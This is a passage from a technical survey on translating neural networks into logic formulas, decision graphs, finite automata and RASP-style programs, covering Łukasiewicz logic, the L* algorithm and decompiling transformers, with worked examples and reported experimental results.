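The axioms "connect" two networks through a series of these graphs, but the intermediate graphs need not correspond to any network, so the theorem does not guarantee a chain of networks from one to the other. For example, r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂) and r(x₂ − x₁) + r(x₁) both compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. To get from one to the other, Zhang and Bölcskei collapse the hidden layer into the output node, rewrite that node's formula with the law for the maximum, and expand the result into two layers again. Between the collapse and the expansion, a single node computes max(x₁, x₂), which no clipped weighted sum can do.

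### The parallel with switching circuits

Zhang and Bölcskei model their approach on Claude Shannon's work on switching circuits. Two switches in series let current through only if both are closed, which corresponds to "and". Two switches in parallel let it through if at least one is closed, which corresponds to "or". Shannon could therefore write a circuit as a Boolean formula, simplify the formula, and read off a smaller circuit. For example, the formula

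x₃ ⊙ ((x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊙ x₂))

describes a circuit with five switches. The two parallel branches are the same, so x₃ ⊙ (x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁), with three switches, is enough.

The same approach can remove parts of a network. Zhang and Bölcskei give a network with the formula

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))

Reordering the second part gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which is always 0. This leaves only x ⊙ y, which a single node can compute.

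However, one can't simply reuse Shannon's simplifications. The circuit example relies on the Boolean law a ⊕ a = a, which means that adding a second identical branch to a circuit has no effect. In a network, identical branches add up, so if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.3 and x₃ = 1, the longer formula has the value 0.6 in Łukasiewicz logic and the shorter one 0.3.

The completeness proof is also harder. A Boolean formula with n variables has only 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the list of inputs that make it true can serve as a standard form. Equivalent formulas share the same standard form, so each can be converted to that form and then into the other. When truth values range between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many inputs and no such list, so Zhang and Bölcskei need Chang's theorem.

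### How long the formulas get

To measure the length of a formula, Zhang and Bölcskei count how many times variables occur in it. If the absolute values of a clipped node's integer weights add up to m, step 2 produces a formula of length at most

2ᵐ − 1

For clip(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), m is 3 and the limit is 7, while the formula above has length 5. For m = 20, the limit is above a million. Substituting each layer's formulas into the next multiplies the lengths.

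The problem is worse for trained networks, whose weights are not integers unless training forces them to be. For rational weights, the procedure in Zhang and Bölcskei's 2026 paper finds a common denominator s and replaces each clipped node with s nodes whose weights are s times as large. Suppose the absolute values of a node's weights add up to 1 and the common denominator is 256. The node becomes 256 nodes with m = 256, and the upper bound on the length of each one's formula is about 10⁷⁷. The actual formulas may be much shorter, but the bound gives no reason to expect them to be readable.

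Depth can help. Consider the function g(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. Its formula can be as short as

(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x)

Applying g to its own output s times gives a zigzag with 2ˢ straight pieces. Substituting the formula for g into itself gives a single formula of length 4ˢ, or 1,024 for s = 5. An older method, which combines the straight pieces without using the layers, gives formulas whose length grows at least as fast as 8ˢ. A substitution graph is shorter than both because it needs only one copy of the short formula per repetition, for a total length of 20 when s = 5. Most of the single formula's length comes from repeating the same intermediate results.

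*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) avoids both sources of growth. Zhang and Bölcskei split a node that can exceed 1 into several nodes. Preto and Finger instead divide its output by an upper limit on its value and multiply the next layer's weights by the same number, so the network keeps the same number of nodes. They also name intermediate results with new variables and add conditions that fix their values. To represent x/3, for example, they introduce a variable z with the conditions z ⊕ z ⊕ z = x and z ≤ 1/3. The second condition is necessary because, when x = 1, every z from 1/3 upwards satisfies the first. The condition w = ¬(w ⊕ w) defines the number 1/3, which is its only solution.

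The total size of these formulas grows only polynomially with the number of bits needed to encode the network. In tests on random networks with ten hidden layers, the construction took less than five seconds on average, even for networks with 500 hidden nodes. The implementation approximates weights by fractions of limited size, so the formulas may not match the original network exactly.

In a comparison on smaller random networks, Preto and Finger's method was faster than an adapted version of Zhang and Bölcskei's method and produced smaller formulas. A third method, which first lists the regions where the network is affine, also produced smaller formulas than the adapted version but was much slower. Following the network's layers therefore does not always give a shorter description.

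### The cost of deciding equivalence

A formula is valid if its value is 1 for every choice of the variables. Two formulas φ and ψ have the same truth function exactly when the formula φ ↔ ψ, whose value is 1 − |φ − ψ|, is valid. As Preto and Finger note, deciding validity in Łukasiewicz logic is coNP-complete, just like the equivalence checks on ReLU networks themselves. Translating networks into formulas therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of checking equivalence, and it adds to that difficulty if the formula is exponentially longer than the network.

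Chang's theorem doesn't make equivalence easy to check either, because it guarantees that a derivation exists but doesn't limit its length. If every true equality had a derivation of polynomial size, one could verify it quickly by checking the derivation, and the complexity classes NP and coNP would be the same. Most computer scientists believe that they are different. If so, then for any polynomial bound, some equivalent networks need a longer derivation between their formulas.

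Preto and Finger propose their formulas mainly for verification, where a computer rather than a person reads them. Researchers have expressed properties such as robustness in Łukasiewicz logic and used them to test existing solvers.

### Trained networks

There is much less evidence that the formulas help people understand trained networks. Preto and Finger's experiments use random weights, and they acknowledge that large formulas may not be readable. Networks that learn short rules are a more promising case. In *Deep neural networks learn cellular automaton rules in many-valued logic*, Zhang (2024) studies cellular automata, which are grids of cells where a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the states of nearby cells. Zhang shows that Łukasiewicz logic can express such rules even when cells have more than two states, and develops a theory of how networks can learn them from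 records of an automaton's behaviour. These rules are very small compared with what most trained networks compute, and nobody appears to have used this translation to make a sizeable trained network readable.

Another option is to restrict the network so that every node has a short formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and whose biases are limited to certain values. For example, a clipped node with weights −1, 1 and 1 computes ¬x₁ ⊙ x₂ ⊙ x₃ if its bias is −1, and ¬x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ if its bias is 1. If its bias is 0, it computes clip(x₂ + x₃ − x₁), which is neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or" of the three inputs or their negations.

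## Networks as graphs of decisions and graphs of states

One can also write a trained network as a decision graph if it takes a fixed number of inputs, or as a state graph if it reads sequences of any length.

### From a ReLU network to a decision graph

A ReLU network is affine on each of its regions, so a list of the regions with their affine functions would describe it exactly. Schlüter and colleagues organise this list as a decision graph called a typed affine decision structure (TADS). Its tests are linear inequalities in the inputs. To evaluate it, one follows the test results from the top and applies the affine function at the end of the path. "Typed" means that each structure has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, which determines which structures one can add or connect.

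The construction uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables instead of numbers. It tracks the current values, written as affine functions of the original inputs, and the conditions that the inputs must meet to reach the current point in the program. An affine layer changes only the values. Each ReLU splits the run into two branches, one where the value is at least 0 and stays the same, and one where it is negative and becomes 0. Because the value is affine in the inputs, each condition is a linear inequality.

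The continuous XOR function shows how this works. A network with two hidden nodes can compute it as

|x − y| = r(x − y) + r(y − x)

The first ReLU tests whether x − y ≥ 0. If x − y is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y − x is positive, so the second ReLU needs no test and the network outputs y − x. If x − y ≥ 0, the second ReLU tests whether y − x ≥ 0. If y − x is negative, the network outputs x − y. Otherwise x and y are equal and the network outputs 0, which also equals x − y, so the second test is unnecessary. The graph then needs only one test, whether x ≥ y.

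Schlüter and colleagues prove that a network and its TADS give the same output for every real input. The graph doesn't preserve the hidden layers, so the single-test graph for |x − y| could equally describe a network with 200 hidden nodes. It also has no standard form, because the same tests can come in different orders. Checking whether two networks are equivalent therefore involves subtracting one graph from the other and looking for any region where the result is not 0. The computation needed grows at most with the product of the two graphs' sizes.

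Schlüter and colleagues did this for two networks they had trained on XOR with different settings. Both came close to the right answers at the four corners of the unit square, the only points where the task fixes the output, so a test on those points would not have revealed how the networks differed elsewhere. Their outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square. When an output of at least 0.5 counted as 1, the networks agreed in the centre and disagreed mainly along the borders between the classes.

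### How the decision graph grows

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and negative values, and each combination may need its own path through the graph. Geometry rules out many of them. If the network has one hidden layer with n nodes and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of n. For 20 hidden nodes, this gives 211 regions with two inputs and 616,666 with ten.

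Depth makes the problem worse. In the zigzag function with 2ˢ straight pieces, no two pieces have the same affine function, so its decision graph needs at least 2ˢ end nodes even after merging identical parts. The network needs only a few more nodes for each repetition of g.

Schlüter and colleagues describe the translation as producing a more transparent but larger representation of the network. For trees small enough to build, Schlüter's later *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025) removes paths that no input can follow and uses the remaining tree to analyse fairness and robustness. It also draws two-dimensional slices through the input space, which show the exact decision boundaries but only for a small part of that space.

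### Finite automata and the Myhill-Nerode relation

For sequences of any length, the simplest state graph is a deterministic finite automaton. It consists of

- a finite alphabet of symbols,
- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state,
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each state and symbol, and
- a set of accepting states.

The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the string. The strings it accepts form its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its strings. A Moore machine is a slightly more general automaton in which each state has one output, and there can be more than two possible outputs.

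Let L be the set of strings to which a network answers "yes". The Myhill-Nerode relation treats two prefixes u and v as equivalent if, for every continuation z,

uz is in L exactly when vz is in L

If the network answers "yes" when the number of 1s is even, every prefix belongs to one of two classes, depending on whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s.

According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, L is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest automaton for L then has one state per class, and it is unique apart from the names of the states. So state graphs, unlike decision graphs, have a standard form.

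The relation depends only on inputs and outputs. If a recurrent network and a transformer give the same answer to every string, they have the same smallest automaton, whatever their weights and activations. As with the two clipping networks, the shared description does not show how each network computes its answers. For example, one might store only whether the number of 1s is even, while the other might count all the 1s and check the total at the end.

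### The L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) finds the smallest automaton for L using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is in L. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a continuation, and each entry is the answer for the prefix followed by the continuation. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state until there is evidence that they differ.

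For "even number of 1s", L* begins with the empty string, written ε, as its only state and its only continuation. The answer for ε is "yes". L* then tries each symbol after ε. The string 0 gets "yes", like ε, but 1 gets "no", which matches no existing state. The table is not closed, so L* adds 1 as a second state. The string 10 gets "no", like 1, and 11 gets "yes", like ε, so the table is now closed. L* proposes an automaton with two states, in which reading a 1 switches states and reading a 0 changes nothing. The automaton is correct, so the search ends without a counterexample.

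Now suppose the network is faulty and accepts only strings with exactly zero or two 1s. All the queries so far get the same answers, so L* proposes the same automaton. This time 1111 is a counterexample, because the automaton accepts it and the network does not. L* adds 1111 and its prefixes to the table. The rows for 1 and 111 are both "no", but appending a 1 gives "yes" for 11 and "no" for 1111. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* adds the continuation 1 to separate the two rows. It then adds the continuation 11 to resolve a similar conflict between ε and 11.

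| Prefix | No continuation | Then 1 | Then 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 11 | yes | no | no |
| 111 | no | no | no |
| 1111 | no | no | no |

The table has four different rows, which correspond to zero, one, two, and three or more 1s. The new automaton has four states and matches the faulty network exactly.

*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that L* works, and separates two assumptions about the replies. If L is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* always stops, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest one for L. Proving that the automaton is correct also requires assuming that the replies never confirm a wrong automaton. For a neural network, it is easy to ensure that counterexamples are genuine by running the network on each one, but much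 harder to ensure that a wrong automaton is never confirmed.

### Why queries alone cannot certify the result

Without further assumptions, no finite number of membership queries can confirm that an automaton matches a network, though they can show that it doesn't. If the longest string tested has m symbols, another network could give the same answers on strings up to that length and different answers on longer ones.

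A limit on the number of states solves this problem in principle. Suppose the proposed automaton has k states and the smallest automaton for L has at most n. If the two differ, they differ on some string of length at most

n + k − 2

We can see why by grouping the states of both automata according to which continuations they accept, up to a given length. At length zero, there are two groups, accepting and non-accepting. Each time the length increases by one, either at least one group splits or no group will ever split again. Since there are at most n + k groups, the splitting must stop within n + k − 2 increases. An automaton that gives the right answer for every string up to this length is therefore correct for all strings.

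The number of tests can still be very large. For example, a network might report even or odd correctly except on one secret string of 20 binary symbols. An automaton for it needs at most 23 states: 21 to track how much of the secret string has appeared so far, and two for all other inputs. But ruling out every possible secret string takes 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*: in the worst case, the number of queries a black-box verifier needs grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

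### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, were the first to use a trained recurrent network to answer queries in the L* algorithm. They answer a membership query by running the network on the string. For equivalence queries, they build a second automaton by dividing the network's space of hidden vectors into regions, treating each region as a state, and using a sample vector from each region to find the transitions.

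They then explore the two automata in parallel. When the automata conflict on a string, the network's classification of that string shows which one is wrong. If it is the automaton from L*, the string becomes a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them. The test inspects the network's internal states, so it isn't a black-box test. It also doesn't certify that the L* automaton matches the network because, as Weiss and colleagues note, the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network.

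The method worked well on small regular languages. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages whose automata have at most five states, in under two seconds per network. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states, and 36 of the extractions produced exactly the right automaton. Most of the others reached the 30-second limit, but the last automaton usually still agreed with the network on more than 99% of test strings. One extraction stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. An older method that divides the space of hidden vectors in advance often produced over 60,000 states and still didn't finish.

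Failed extractions often revealed something about the network. One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Extraction soon showed that the network also wrongly accepted "25.net". After 400 seconds, extraction had still not produced an adequate automaton, and one proposed automaton with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

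Later work has extended extraction to other settings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) deals with very large or infinite alphabets, and other researchers have turned recurrent networks into Python programs by first converting them to state machines.

### Automata from transformers

A transformer doesn't pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it is less clear which values to divide into regions. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the final output step. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven regular languages, with three runs per language. They then extracted a Moore machine from each transformer and tested both on strings of 100 symbols.

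For five of the languages, all three runs recovered the target machine. On Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and only 46% of their answers near the end of the long strings were right. Two of the three extractions still returned the exact two-state machine. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machines matched the transformers on only 50% of the answers near the end of long strings. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The Parity result shows that it can also find that machine when the transformer has not learned the language, because the equivalence test can end before it reaches the strings where the network fails.

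Extraction was more useful when the transformers were trained only on strings from the target language. One such language contains only strings of 1s. A correct machine needs a state that rejects everything after the first 0, but the training strings never reach that state. The extracted machines lacked it. Near the end of the test strings, they matched the transformers' answers perfectly, and those answers were always wrong about the language. The automaton therefore described what the network had learned, even though this differed from what its designers intended.

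In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first train a recurrent network to imitate both the transformer's answers and its final internal representation. They then use the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from the recurrent network. In their main experiment, the transformer learned 11 of the 16 regular languages tested. For eight of these, the automaton and the transformer agreed on every test string, and for the other three they agreed on 95% to 99%.

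The transformer failed to learn the other five languages. For four of these, the automaton agreed with it on only 69% to 76% of strings. Zhang and colleagues report that automata for poorly learned languages have around 30 states, which they take as a sign that the transformer memorised patterns instead of learning the rule. For the fifth language, Parity, the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, even though the recurrent network it was extracted from agreed on only 50%. High agreement with the transformer therefore doesn't show that both steps of the extraction worked.

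Adriaensen and Maene object that the intermediate network is unnecessary and that the automaton's states correspond to that network's hidden states rather than the transformer's. This matters only if the automaton is meant to describe the transformer's internal steps. A description of inputs and outputs can be judged by its agreement rate with the transformer, regardless of how the automaton was produced.

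### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In the languages above, each string has a fixed answer. Language models instead predict probabilities for the next symbol, so a state graph for them also needs probabilities. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests whether such a graph can be recovered from a transformer when the process that produced the data is known.

The data come from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. At each step the model produces a random symbol, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then moves at random to its next state. The transformer receives only the symbols. In the "easy" version, most states have one symbol they produce much more often than the others. In the "medium" version the states are harder to tell apart, and in the "hard" version they produce all the symbols at similar rates. X trained five two-layer transformers on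 each version, and all 15 came close to the best possible predictions.

The method sorts a transformer's activations into four clusters and matches the clusters to the true hidden states on one set of sequences. On new sequences, it counts how often the activations move from each cluster to each of the others. The first three rows of the table show how far the transition probabilities given by these counts are from the true ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical.

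| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Error, untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Error, clusters in shuffled order | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Extra effect of swapping between clusters | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

In the easy version, the trained transformer's transitions are far more accurate than the shuffled ones, but an untrained transformer's are almost as accurate, because the symbols carry so much information about the hidden state that even random weights preserve it. Training makes a clear difference only in the medium version, and in the hard version the method does no better than chance.

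The last row reports a test of whether the clusters matter to the transformer's predictions. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, which is called an interchange intervention. If the clusters work like states, an activation from the same cluster should change the prediction less than one from a different cluster. The difference between the two effects, shown in the table, is large in the easy version and almost disappears in the hard one. X also replaced activations with the average activation of a chosen cluster. In the easy version this moved the prediction towards the corresponding state's symbol probabilities, but in the hard version the right cluster worked hardly better than a wrong one.

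These tests favor the state graph because the method receives the correct number of states and uses the true states to label the clusters, which would not be possible for a model trained on ordinary text. One reason to expect failure in the hard version is that the symbols rarely reveal the hidden state with certainty, so the best predictor has to track a probability for each of the four states. These probabilities can take many more than four combinations of values, so a good predictor of a process with four hidden states need not have four states itself.

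### Networks that count

Some tasks have no finite state graph. To recognise balanced parentheses, a network must track how many are still open. The prefixes "(", "((" and "(((" belong to different Myhill-Nerode classes because each needs a different number of closing parentheses. This sequence continues without limit, so there are infinitely many classes.

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks on this task, with parentheses nested up to 11 levels deep. L* first produced automata that were correct up to a small depth, and each counterexample increased the depth by one. The automata reached depth 8 before the pattern broke down or time ran out. With counterexamples found by random sampling instead, they reached only depths 2 and 3. The steady growth suggests that the networks had learned something like a counter, although no single automaton in the series shows this. The search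 eventually found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, so that network's counter was imperfect.

Any recurrent network on a real computer has finitely many states, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. A network with a hidden state of 100 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, could be in up to 2³²⁰⁰ states. A finite automaton that describes it therefore exists, but neither the automaton nor this limit on the number of states is of practical use.

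A transformer can attend to all earlier positions, so the information available to it grows with the input. One example is the small transformers that find the most frequent character in a string. After a string of n a's, it takes more than n b's to change the answer, so an automaton would need a separate state for each n. A short program can describe this behaviour for strings of any length, while a finite automaton can describe it only up to a fixed difference between the counts.

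Weighted automata can do some kinds of counting. In a weighted automaton, each transition has a numerical weight. The output for a string is a sum over all paths that read the string, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Two states are enough to count the 1s in a string. The automaton starts in state A, can move from A to B when it reads a 1, and can stay in either state on any symbol. If all these transitions have weight 1 and the sum includes only paths that end in B, a string with five 1s has five such paths, so the output is 5.

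Agarwal and colleagues propose to approximate one-layer transformers by weighted automata. They first rewrite the attention step as a recurrent calculation and then fit a weighted automaton to its outputs on all short strings. The calculation needs information from the final token at its first step, so it doesn't read the string strictly from left to right as an automaton does. The number of short strings grows exponentially with their length, and Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested the method on trained transformers.

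## Programs read off from the weights

A short program can describe some networks that no finite automaton can. Reading such a program off from the weights requires a programming language whose instructions resemble the network's own operations.

### RASP and Tracr

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed such a language for transformers, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Its instructions work on sequences as long as the input. Element-wise instructions change each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other instructions, "select" and "aggregate", together function as an attention head. "Select" marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages values over the marked positions. For example, a program can count how often each character occurs by selecting all pairs of positions with the same character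 and counting the pairs for each position. For "hello", the result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

A RASP program shows that a transformer could solve a task in a certain way, not that a trained transformer does. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer that reached 99.9% accuracy on a counting task, with attention patterns like those of their program. But they had trained it to copy those patterns as well as to give the right answers.

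*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler builds a small MLP or attention head for each instruction, arranges these in layers, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. One example program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The compiled transformer's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current character is "x", and one holds the fraction. Researchers can test interpretability methods on such a model because they know the algorithm it implements.

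Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to invert the compiler. They compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs and trained a transformer to predict each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new examples, the prediction matched the original program exactly in 26% of cases and computed the same function in 73%. In one case, the two programs differed only where one took the absolute value of a number and the other replaced negative numbers with 0. This had no effect because the number was a count, which is never negative.

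Compiled weights are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, while ordinary training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. Thurnherr and Riesen call this difference one of the main obstacles to using their method in practice.

### From recurrent networks to Python

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) worked with trained recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), first looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights by applying symmetries.

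MIPS next makes the hidden states discrete. In many of these networks, the hidden vectors form tight clusters or a regular grid. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for instance, it equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, so MIPS can store the integer k instead. The network is now a state machine, and a table lists how its bits or integers change at each step. Finally, MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that fit the table and inserts them into a Python loop.

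For a network that adds two binary numbers, MIPS found four clusters and interpreted them as two bits. If c and d are the next two digits and b is the carried bit, the program computes

output = b XOR c XOR d

next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

The program adds binary numbers in the ordinary way, digit by digit with carrying. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that it adds all binary numbers correctly, not only those in the test set.

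The simplification step made a large difference to some programs. One network was trained to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without simplification, its program had five interlocking equations with constants such as 190 and 480. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Some of the failed programs were nearly correct, but noise in the hidden states had put a few wrong entries in the table. MIPS failed on other tasks because the network stored continuous quantities, for example when the network had to find the most frequent number in a list. Continuous quantities are normal in a transformer, because attention heads compute averages.

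### The operations of D-RASP

Huang and colleagues, who recovered the program that finds the most frequent character, decompile ordinary trained transformers into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). This language replaces RASP's yes-or-no selection with the graded attention of a real transformer.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position i, token(i) is a vector with a 1 in the place of the current symbol and 0 everywhere else, and pos(i) marks the position in the same way. Four operations produce everything else:

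- Select: α(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ A k(j)
- Aggregate: v(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) w(j)
- Element-wise operation: v(i) = f(v₁(i), …, vₙ(i))
- Project: p(i) = B v(i)

Select uses two existing variables, q and k, and a matrix A to compute a score for how strongly position i attends to position j. A simpler version uses only k(j). Aggregate adds up one or more of these scores, converts the totals into weights a(i, j) that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of a variable w over the positions up to i. If there are no scores, all the weights are equal. The element-wise operation applies any function f at each position. Project uses a matrix B to turn a variable into a score for each possible next symbol, and the program adds up the scores for each symbol to make its prediction.

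The advantage of this language is that the rows and columns of A and B usually stand for symbols or positions, so a person can read an entry of A as, say, how strongly an "a" attends to an earlier "b". The dimensions of the residual stream generally have no such meaning.

### An exact program with millions of lines

Layer normalisation, with its input-dependent divisor, stands in the way of an exact translation. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor with almost no effect on the network's outputs:

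LayerNorm(x) ≈ γ′ · (x − mean(x)) + β

They call this the linear layer norm assumption. Once it holds, the step merges into the matrices next to it.

The main theorem applies when the replacement is exact. For every GPT-2-type transformer that meets this condition, one can use its parameters to write down a D-RASP program with the same input-output map. The residual stream at each layer is also a linear combination of the program's variables, so the program preserves the network's internal steps as well as its outputs.

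The proof follows the network layer by layer. At the start, the residual stream at position i is

E token(i) + P pos(i)

where E and P are the embedding matrices for symbols and positions. An attention score is a product of two such sums, one for position i and one for position j. Multiplying it out gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes a select operation. For example, if Q and K are the matrices that the head uses to compare positions, the matrix for the symbol-symbol term is EᵀQᵀKE. The head then averages both token and pos with the resulting weights, which creates two new variables. The MLP becomes an element-wise operation, and the next layer repeats the process with a longer list of variables.

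This list grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each head creates a new version of every existing variable, so four heads multiply the number of variables by five. Splitting the MLP into a separate function for each input doubles the number again. After four layers, the original two variables have become 20,000. Each head also needs a select operation for every pair of variables. The program has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers. About 99% of the lines in the larger program are select operations in the last layer.

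### Pruning and library primitives

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove the parts that have little effect on the output. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection between parts of the network. When a gate closes, a constant vector replaces whatever the connection carried. Training then adjusts the gates and constants to minimise

D + λ · (expected number of open gates)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and pruned networks. A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate program. The same training chooses the constants that replace the divisors in layer normalisation.

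This doesn't require writing out all 16 million lines, because the first stage prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, which removes many lines at once. The second stage unfolds what remains into separate paths through the network and prunes those. It also tries to split each MLP into a sum of functions with one input each, which are easier to interpret. The last stage prunes individual select operations.

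The remaining matrices and functions are still lists of numbers, either taken from the network or newly fitted. The method tries to replace them with primitives from a small library. The matrix primitives include the identity matrix, which makes a position attend to positions with a matching symbol, and a shifted identity matrix, which makes it attend to the previous position. For element-wise operations, the library includes a function that leaves its input unchanged and one that replaces the largest entry with 1 and the others with 0. The method keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the network closely enough.

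These primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. For the rest, a person has to inspect a heat map of the matrix or a sample of the function's inputs and outputs. A program with few lines can therefore be more complex than it looks. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one contains a matrix with over 22,000 entries, and another contains a function that matched no primitive. Both have a clear pattern, but a person had to recognise that the matrix favours numbers slightly larger than the current one and that the function picks out the strongest candidate.

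### The most frequent character

Written in simplified notation, the program for the most frequent character is

1. a = aggregate(token), with equal weights
2. scores = project(a), with the identity matrix for letters
3. prediction = softmax(scores)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the string is "abbcb". The network receives it with a marker at each end, making seven symbols. At the end marker, line 1 gives a frequency of 3/7 for "b" and 1/7 for each of the other symbols. Line 2 uses the frequencies of the letters as their scores and ignores the markers. "b" gets the highest score, which is the correct answer.

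Pruning reduced 56 lines to this three-line program for the one-layer network, and 16,201,616 lines to the same program for the four-layer network. The program gave the same answer as the one-layer network on 99% of test strings. It was slightly more accurate than that network on long strings, so it does not reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks on this task from different random starting points. After pruning, the networks had seven different computation graphs among them, but all ten produced the same program. This is partly because a program doesn't record which head performs an operation.

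### Brackets nested up to four deep

The second example concerns strings of brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. The brackets must balance, and at most four may be open at the same time. At each position, the network has to report all the symbols that could come next, including the end of the string. The recovered program is

1. f = aggregate(token), with equal weights
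2. g = element-wise operation on f
3. scores = project(g), with the identity matrix
4. prediction = sigmoid(scores)

The sigmoid function turns each score into a separate yes-or-no judgement, so several symbols can be valid at once.

Line 1 computes the frequencies of "a", "b" and the start marker. The marker is needed because "aab" and "aabaab" both have twice as many opening brackets as closing ones, but "aab" leaves one bracket open and "aabaab" leaves two. The marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency can be used as a unit. After "aab", the frequencies of "a", "b" and the marker are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The first two differ by 1/4, which is one unit, so one bracket is open. After "aabaab", the frequencies are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The first two differ by 2/7, which is two units, so two brackets are open.

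The function in line 2 then applies three rules:

- "a" may follow if the difference is less than four units.
- "b" may follow if "a" is more frequent than "b".
- The string may end if "a" and "b" are equally frequent.

No primitive matched this function, so Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from its outputs on sample inputs. The full program agreed with the network on 99% of test strings.

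This language is regular, so a finite automaton can also describe it. The automaton has one state for each number of open brackets from 0 to 4 and one for invalid strings, and it updates its state after every symbol. According to the D-RASP program, the network instead averages over the whole string at each position and never stores a running count.

### Length generalisation

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) argues that short RASP programs are easy for transformers to represent. On that basis, it conjectures that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve the task on longer ones. If this happens because the transformer learns such a program, networks that generalise to longer inputs should be easier to decompile.

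Huang and colleagues tested this on small transformers with one to four layers, each trained on a single task with inputs of up to 50 symbols. They counted a network as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. A decompilation succeeded if the program matched the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols, so a successful program could still differ from the network on one input in ten. An input counted as a match only if the program agreed with the network at every position where training had scored the network's answers.

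The table shows the results for the network that generalised best on each task.

| Tasks | Decompiled | Not decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, network generalised | 8 | 0 |
| Algorithmic, network did not generalise | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages, network generalised | 9 | 5 |
| Formal languages, network did not generalise | 0 | 3 |

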